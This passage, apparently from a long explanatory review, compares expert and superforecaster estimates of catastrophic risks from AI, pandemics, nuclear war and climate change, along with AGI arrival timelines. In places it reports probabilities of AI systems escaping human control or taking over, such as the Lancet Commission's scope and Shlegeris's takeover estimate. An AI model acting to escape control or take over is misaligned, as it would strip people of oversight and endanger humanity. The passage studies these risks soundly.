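| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 17% |

Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. That would put AI anywhere from 3.3% to 30% and engineered pandemics from 1.1% to 10%. These ranges overlap, so engineered pandemics could be the greater risk. Climate change and nuclear war, at 0.03% to 0.3% each, would stay below both.

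In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), a talk he also published as an essay, Ord described how four of the risks had changed since he wrote the book, but he did not produce a new table. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. The highest paths for future emissions had become much less likely, and the IPCC had narrowed its range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, so extreme warming was less likely too. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made a clash between nuclear powers more likely, a new arms race seemed to be starting, and a major funder of work on preventing nuclear war had left the field. The two risks are equal in the 2020 table, so these changes would put nuclear war ahead.

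Ord described both encouraging and worrying changes in the risks from pandemics and AI. Covid-19 exposed how poorly many governments handle a pandemic, but it also showed how fast scientists can now make a vaccine. The most advanced AI systems had once been agents that learned games by trial and error, but developers had since turned to language models. Ord found this somewhat reassuring because language models learn from human writing and so start with some grasp of human ideas and values. He was more worried by the race between companies to build more powerful systems, though governments had begun to pay attention.

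### How the tournament worked

The XPT's organisers recruited 89 superforecasters, 65 domain experts and 15 specialists in extinction risk generally, according to the Hindustan Times' *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* (2023). Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and shared their reasoning. In the third stage the organisers put experts and superforecasters in teams together, and in the fourth each team could read another team's forecasts and arguments before settling on its own forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at any stage until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI forecasts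 therefore predate most of the progress that people have in mind when they discuss AI risk today.

The organisers paid for accuracy and also rewarded explanations that helped other people forecast better. Taking part was far more work than filling in a questionnaire. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for comments from a dozen teammates with mostly anonymous usernames, by which time the participant had forgotten most of the details.

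### What the tournament found

The table shows the median forecasts. Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table has dashes because Hadshar and the institute give the experts' medians by date only for AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
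| Catastrophe from nuclear war | Experts | – | – | 8% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | Experts | – | – | 20% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Extinction from AI | Experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | Experts | – | – | 0.55% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
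| Extinction from any cause | Experts | – | – | 6% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The 3% forecast for AI came from AI specialists, and the 0.55% forecast for nuclear war came from specialists in nuclear war. Because different people gave the two figures, the gap between them may partly reflect who was asked, which is the problem a shared panel is meant to solve. The superforecasters were the only group that rated every risk.

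The superforecasters' ranking depends on the date. They thought extinction by 2030 was ten times as likely from nuclear war as from AI. For extinction by 2050, they rated AI three times as likely a cause as nuclear war, and for 2100, five times. They rated nuclear war the more likely cause of catastrophe at every date, but its lead shrank from fifty-fold for 2030 to less than two-fold for 2100. One would expect this shift if dangerous AI systems have yet to arrive, since nuclear weapons already exist. Forecasters who expect such systems sooner would probably rank AI above nuclear war at an earlier date.

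Engineered pathogens are missing from the table because the institute's funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous information. The organisers asked about them only in a separate survey after the tournament. The superforecasters' median probabilities by 2100 were 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. Participants gave these answers once, without the months of argument that informed their other forecasts.

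The tournament's published forecasts by cause include none for climate change. The category for non-anthropogenic dangers covers only those that people don't cause, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Forecasters could still count climate change in their answers about all causes. The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural events add up to about 8%, against a total of 9.05%. Medians don't have to add up, so the difference is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the superforecasters did not see climate change as a leading cause of sudden mass death. For extinction, the named causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% total, so either the superforecasters saw a good deal of danger from other causes or adding the medians is misleading.

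The organisers also asked participants how they would divide money and researchers among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second when dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending on catastrophic risks. Hadshar suggests they thought work on AI risk was underfunded at the time, even though work on nuclear war deserved more in total.

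The sample may have affected the results. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a priority. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement argued that experts who sign up for months of debate about extinction with strangers are probably more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues, and so more likely to take extinction seriously.

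The question format may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, since most experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. At the time, nobody had tested this on either group. Such a bias would change the size of the estimates much more than the ranking of the risks, because participants used the same format for every risk.

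### Samotsvety and Metaculus

Samotsvety, a forecasting group, published estimates in October 2024 for a much smaller kind of disaster. Seven members estimated the chance that each danger would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. Some questions got only three answers.

| Danger | Combined estimate | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| War of any kind | 23% | 18% to 40% |
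| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15% to 30% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Accidents with biological or chemical agents | 2.4% | 0.8% to 10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2% to 2% |

The categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some disasters more than once. For example, a disaster caused by a biological weapon designed by AI and used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war.

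Natural pandemics rank near the top because the threshold is only a million deaths. The forecasters counted four in the past hundred years that would pass it, including Covid-19 and HIV/AIDS. That suggests a 4% chance each year, or 34% over a decade, which they adjusted downwards. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at less than a three-hundredth of the risk from engineered ones, but he was estimating the chance that each would end humanity's prospects. His figure for supervolcanoes comes to about 0.001% per decade, a thousandth of Samotsvety's 1% for volcanoes, mainly because Samotsvety counted much smaller eruptions. For climate change, one forecaster cited a World Health Organization projection of 250,000 additional deaths a year by 2050, a quarter of the threshold.

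The forecasters disagreed most about AI. One gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths in one year if it arrived, and a 20% chance if it didn't. That makes an overall chance of (0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.4, or 40%. Another put the overall chance at 1%. Samotsvety's combined figure also depends on its method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7% for the six answers on AI. Their median is 13% and their ordinary average is 17%. Because only six people answered, the "10%" is best read as the middle of a wide disagreement.

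Metaculus collects forecasts from anyone who signs up and updates the combined figure as people change their minds. Users estimate the chance that some disaster will kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100, then the chance that a particular danger would be the cause, and then the chance that the toll would reach 95%. Around 2023, their answers implied that AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens each had about a 10% chance of killing at least 10% of humanity, while climate change had a 1.6% chance. For a toll of 95% or more, the chances were 7.2% for AI, 0.9% for engineered pathogens, 0.4% for nuclear war and 0.02% for climate change.

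These forecasts contradict one another. The combined forecast for 95% of humanity dying from any cause was 4.2%, lower than the figure for AI alone. This can happen because different users answer different questions and nobody has to reconcile the results. The figures also change over time. In 2023, Hadshar listed Metaculus at 3.99% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity and 1.9% for extinction from AI. In 2024, a Samotsvety forecaster quoted Metaculus at 5% for the first question. A Metaculus figure is of little use without its date and exact question.

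One commenter on the XPT announcement noted that the blogger Scott Alexander had singled out Samotsvety and Metaculus for strong results in forecasting competitions, and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical XPT superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a very small sample. Still, the higher estimates are a reason not to treat the XPT superforecasters' low numbers as the view of good forecasters in general.

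### Assessments by institutions

Governments and journals have also begun to compare these dangers. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to have them assessed. The research organisation RAND produced an assessment for the government that covers AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024).

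The medical journal *The Lancet* published a broader ranking in October 2026. Its 35-member Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health sorted hundreds of threats into four tiers and presented the results at the World Health Summit in Berlin (*Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*). The top tier is for "threats with the potential to lead to human extinction by 2100", as the report is quoted in the Hindustan Times (*Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*). It contains nuclear conflict, with the famine that would follow, and the malicious use of AI, including to develop bioweapons. Climate change is in the second tier with natural pandemics, conventional war, smoking, obesity and ten other threats.

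The Commission's categories differ from the forecasters'. Engineered pandemics have no separate entry and fall under AI if someone used AI to design the pathogen. Despite its name, "malicious use" also covers AI systems that escape human control, according to a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. So the Commission's ranking can't show whether AI takeover or an engineered pandemic is the greater danger.

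The Commission measured the threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or healthy years of life lost. Someone who dies at 50 but could have lived in good health to 80 loses 30 healthy years. Ten years with an illness that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as two years lost. For each threat, the commissioners modelled a better and a worse future from 2025 to 2100. The difference between them is the number of healthy years that good decisions could save. A Greek report, HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* (2026), lists three tests for counting a threat as catastrophic. The threat had to be able to cause the loss of at least a billion healthy years by 2100, there had to be enough data to model it, and governments had to be able to do something meaningful about it.

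The worse climate future, with 4.4°C of warming, would bring the loss of 1.89 billion more healthy years than the better one, with about 1.8°C, according to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*. That figure leaves out the harm that would happen even at 1.8°C. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that malicious AI could lead to the loss of about 10.4 billion healthy years, roughly the same as obesity or natural pandemics. The obesity figure rests on a great deal of data, but the AI figure is theoretical, since no malicious use of AI has yet caused a global disaster, and the forecasters who worked with the Commission disagreed widely about the risk.

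Healthy years lost can't be converted back into a probability of extinction. If all 8.3 billion people alive died at once, with perhaps 40 healthy years left each, the loss would be about 330 billion years. A 3% chance of that loss works out to about 10 billion years, the same as the near-certain loss from widespread obesity. The tiers don't give probabilities either, because any threat that could cause extinction goes in the top tier, however unlikely that outcome is. An editorial published with the report said that both top-tier dangers were unlikely and that the aim was to prompt action, not to rank threats.

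### Where the rankings agree

The table compares how the sources rank AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. A danger is missing from a ranking if the source didn't rate it separately.

| Source | Outcome | Order, most dangerous first |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | AI, engineered pandemics, then nuclear war and climate change level |
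| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | AI, nuclear war, engineered pandemics |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | Nuclear war, AI, engineered pandemics |
| Metaculus, about 2023 | At least 95% of humanity dead by 2100 | AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change |
| Samotsvety, 2024 | More than 1 million deaths in one year, within ten years | AI, climate change, biological weapons |
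| Lancet Commission, 2026 | Potential to cause extinction by 2100 | AI and nuclear war level, then climate change |

AI comes first or joint first in all of these rankings where the outcome is extinction or something close to it. Climate change comes last or joint last among the same rankings, but only three of them include it, so the evidence for its position is thinner than for AI's.

The sources disagree about whether engineered pandemics or nuclear war is more dangerous. Ord rates engineered pandemics as more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause extinction. Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on the ratio between nuclear war and natural dangers. Hadshar writes that they also agree on how AI compares with these, but Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, and the superforecasters'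 is only five times theirs. Ord's broader definition of the outcome may explain some of this.

AI ranks first largely because forecasters think an AI catastrophe is more likely than other catastrophes to kill everyone. Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe puts that chance at roughly 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear war and 1% for engineered pathogens. The experts' medians give 25% for AI and 7% for nuclear war. Metaculus forecasts from around 2023 implied that three-quarters of AI catastrophes would kill at least 95% of humanity. A reader who accepts the forecasters' other views but doubts that an AI would hunt down the last survivors has good reason to rank nuclear war level with AI or above it.

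The rankings are also less independent than they look. Sandberg, Bostrom and Ord all worked at the same institute in Oxford, many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism, and Samotsvety's forecasters cited Metaculus in their reasoning. But the XPT's superforecasters, few of whom had such ties, also rated AI the most likely cause of extinction by 2100. Christopher Murray, the Lancet Commission's co-chair, said that when the commissioners began work three years earlier, the major threats they had in mind were conflict, climate change and pandemics.

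## Forecasts for artificial intelligence

Any forecast of an AI catastrophe depends on estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe once it exists. Forecasters can agree on the overall risk but disagree about both estimates. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, puts the overall risk at 10%. So does someone who is certain that AGI will arrive but gives it a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If both learned that AGI was a year away, the first person's forecast would rise to 50% and the second's would stay at 10%.

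For any horizon, the full calculation is:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe if no AGI)

The second half isn't zero, because people could fight a war or design a pathogen with AI that falls well short of AGI.

In the XPT's follow-up survey, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among AI experts when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. If nearly all the danger came from AGI arriving by 2070, these forecasts would imply about a 23% chance of AGI by then according to the superforecasters and about 33% according to the experts. This calculation is rough because the figures are medians and AGI that arrived in 2080 could also cause extinction by 2100.

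If both groups became 80% sure of AGI by 2070 and kept their other views, the superforecasters' total would more than triple, to about 0.8%, and the experts' would more than double, to about 4.8%. The experts' total would still be six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. Most of the disagreement between the two groups is therefore about how dangerous AGI would be. The superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's premises in 2023 also disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about the danger, not the arrival.

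The two estimates aren't fully independent. If AGI arrives in 2030 instead of 2065, people have less time to prepare, and there are more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. Someone who comes to expect AGI sooner may therefore have good reason to raise their estimate of the risk too.

### When very capable AI might arrive

The longest series of arrival forecasts comes from surveys that Katja Grace has led for the research group AI Impacts. Her team asks people who have published at leading AI conferences about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. In the 2016 survey, the combined answers gave this a 50% chance by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news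 article.

Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published their answers only in September 2026. About 2,050 of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where Grace's team finds people to invite.

When Grace's team asked about machines taking over every occupation, instead of every task, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of arrival forecasts, suggests that respondents may picture a world where people still want human priests, or that they may not have thought very carefully. Oddly, the median researcher in 2023 also gave a 25% chance that machines would do every task better than people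 by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

The published dates also depend on statistical choices. Each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A date such as 2042 is therefore less precise than it sounds.

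These researchers have mostly predicted progress too late, where their forecasts can be checked. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, and a year later they said 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks AI may already have done it in 2023 and certainly had by 2024. Company leaders, who in early 2025 were predicting AGI within two to five years, have instead predicted progress too early. They see new systems before anyone else, but their need to raise money gives them a reason to predict rapid progress.

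After ChatGPT came out, generalist forecasters moved their dates for AGI much earlier. In the XPT, 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety gave it 28% by 2030, using the same definition, which comes from Metaculus. Metaculus users put AGI about 50 years away as recently as 2020, but by February 2026 they gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than in their forecasts from a year before. The four-part definition requires skill with robots, which may make the forecast dates later, but 80,000 Hours objects that an AI could meet it without being able to manage a long project or do most remote jobs.

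LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, uses a stricter test for office work and leaves out physical work. The AI must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a human at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 standards. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

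The 2050 date is conditional, so an expert with the median views would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% in about 2057. The forecasts are for when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a company builds it.

People who work on existential risk expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and nobody gave a date after 2045. The survey defined AGI as a system able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. That includes a lot of physical work, which LEAP's definition leaves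 out, and some respondents said their dates would be a year or more earlier for computer work alone. An easier definition therefore can't explain why their dates are so much earlier than LEAP's.

A single date can also hide how unsure a forecaster is. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a research group, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. Eli Lifland's equivalent dates were 2028 and 2165. The title of the scenario the group is best known for, *AI 2027*, suggests a more confident prediction.

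All of these forecasts predate the series of mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in autumn 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited that progress as a major reason for expecting superintelligence sooner. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a debate on 27 November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

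| Forecasters | When they answered | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI that meets Metaculus's four-part definition | 25% by about 2048 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of 2025 jobs | 50% by 2033 |
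| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AI that meets the four-part definition | 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Affordable AI that beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100, 50% by about 2057 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2047 if it happens |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | Expected by 2030 |
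| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

Two individuals can't show how a whole panel would have changed its forecasts, and mathematics may be a poor guide to other work, since a computer can check a proof but not a business plan. But there were already signs in the spring that LEAP's experts were underestimating the pace of AI progress. The panel forecast results on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR rates software tasks by how long a human expert needs for them, then finds the longest ones that an AI completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, an increase of more than four-fifths of what the median expert expected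 by the end of the year.

The panel's broader views have changed slowly. LEAP asks panelists to rate AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### How likely it is to end in disaster

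In 2023 Grace's team asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question covers two outcomes and sets no date, but journalists often describe the result, one of the most quoted in the field, as the chance of human extinction.

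According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question. The second version added "within the next 100 years", and the median was still 5%. The third asked only about disasters that follow from people being unable to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so the medians of 5% and 10% are inconsistent. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. A difference of five percentage points between two such surveys may therefore come entirely from the wording.

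In the December 2024 survey, the median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose much less, to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump this far when only a few of them change their minds. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question. In 2024, the figure was 51% across all three versions. AI researchers probably became more worried, but much less than twice as worried.

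The median also doesn't show how widely the researchers disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that, for 2024, a quarter of respondents put the probability at 1% or lower and a quarter put it at 25% or higher. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A smaller poll by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet also found wide disagreement among 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little is known to give any number.

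Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. Grace answers that the invitation doesn't mention risk, and that in 2023 the respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. Critics also suspect that people who write 5% may mean something tiny. Grace finds this unlikely, since someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would naturally round it to 0% or 1%. Both replies defend the median fairly convincingly.

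Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to how AI Impacts framed the question, and this criticism is harder to answer. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. The AI Impacts median is best treated as a forecast of existential catastrophe from AI. It gives an upper limit on the probability the typical researcher assigns to extinction, but doesn't estimate that probability.

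In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. When Grace's team asked in the 2024 survey which scenarios over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83% chose the spread of false information and 46% chose powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio reports that only 3% of the more than 4,000 AI researchers in a separate study named existential risk as their main concern. These results are consistent with a 10% median, because a researcher can think disaster has a one in ten chance of happening eventually and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here.

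The safety leaders at the February 2026 summit gave much higher numbers. Their median for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 gave 70% or more. Most people who attend such a summit have already decided that the danger is serious enough to devote their careers to. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in the dates they expected account for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

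Several respondents separated the two outcomes in their comments. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Discussing the results, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave AI takeover about a 35% chance within ten years. He mostly agreed with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction over the next 300 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction. Shlegeris could therefore truthfully answer a vague question about AI doom with either 35% or 9%.

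LEAP's question covers only deaths. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate, under two scenarios, the chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians.

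| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecast risk is about twelve times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2030, and five times as high for 2050 and 2100. The gap is probably larger for 2030 because dangerous systems may arrive later in the slow scenario. Readers can combine the two rows using their own estimate of how likely rapid progress is. Ignoring intermediate scenarios, a 10% chance of rapid progress gives a risk of (0.1 × 10%) + (0.9 × 2%) = 2.8% by 2100, and a 50% chance gives 6%. Someone who moved from 10% to 50% after the events of autumn 2026 would roughly double their forecast without changing their view of how dangerous AI is in either scenario.

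Even the forecast in the rapid row, which assumes that AI matches the best humans at nearly everything by 2030, is fairly reassuring compared with other expert forecasts. The median expert gives a 10% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The XPT's experts gave 12% for the same outcome in 2022, without assuming rapid progress. The LEAP forecast shows that a forecaster can expect AGI soon without expecting a very high risk, but LEAP uses a different panel from the XPT, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

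For the rapid scenario, experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100. The institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's total risk, and the median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Dividing the slow scenario's 2% AI risk by 30% suggests a total risk of just under 7%. In both scenarios, that leaves about five percentage points for causes other than AI, although calculating from medians makes this figure approximate. Experts seem to think that fast progress makes AI more dangerous but has little effect on other risks. Some panellists rejected the distinction between AI and other risks, arguing that AI is becoming so involved in war, disease and everything else that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

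In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and societies have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules, in which case an early accident could reduce the long-run risk. The panel's other answers give this view some support, since the median expert and the median superforecaster both saw a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

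A forecast that rules out government intervention should therefore be higher. Kestin and Soares collected such forecasts by polling the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They used the AI Impacts question but told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median person chose the 40–60% range beforehand and the 60–80% range afterwards. Most of the gap from the researchers' 5% probably comes from who attends such a talk, so the poll can't show how much the added assumption matters. People who knew little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates, and 60% of them did. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

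Some of the highest published estimates come from people who have worked at the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was greater than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That is more than twice the probability that LEAP's experts gave for a far smaller disaster by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. In interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published that autumn, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees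 through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. These estimates are evidence that some well-informed people are very worried, but not of what the typical employee of an AI company thinks.

### Forecasts of smaller AI disasters

Some recent forecasts look alarming mainly because they cover events much smaller than an existential catastrophe. In the same survey, LEAP's panel estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths (about the toll of a bad coach crash) or $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

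The largest recent study of this kind is a Delphi exercise that MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative ran in late 2025 and published in June 2026. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes how 272 experts from 37 countries gave their answers over three anonymous rounds. They considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons, and estimated how severe the harm from each would be by 2030. They judged that 18 of the 24 have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if the world carries on as usual.

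"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to something intangible such as democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, around 800 times lower than LEAP's threshold for a global catastrophe. A risk can also meet the definition without killing anyone. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. If the experts were adding up losses over the whole period, five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion without any contribution from AI.

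The experts also estimated what would happen if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Every risk fell, but all 24 stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. AI may be only one of many causes of inequality and environmental harm, which develop slowly. As banks, armies and newsrooms adopt AI, it will play some part in almost every large failure they have, so the experts may have counted harm that would have happened anyway.

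The Delphi results are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it couldn't be lower than the largest single risk. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happened, a one in four chance that the first would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, even though an event needs only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion to count. Part of the gap must arise because the Delphi study counted intangible harm and LEAP didn't. Rating each category separately may also have raised the Delphi experts' estimates.

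## Forecasts for engineered pandemics

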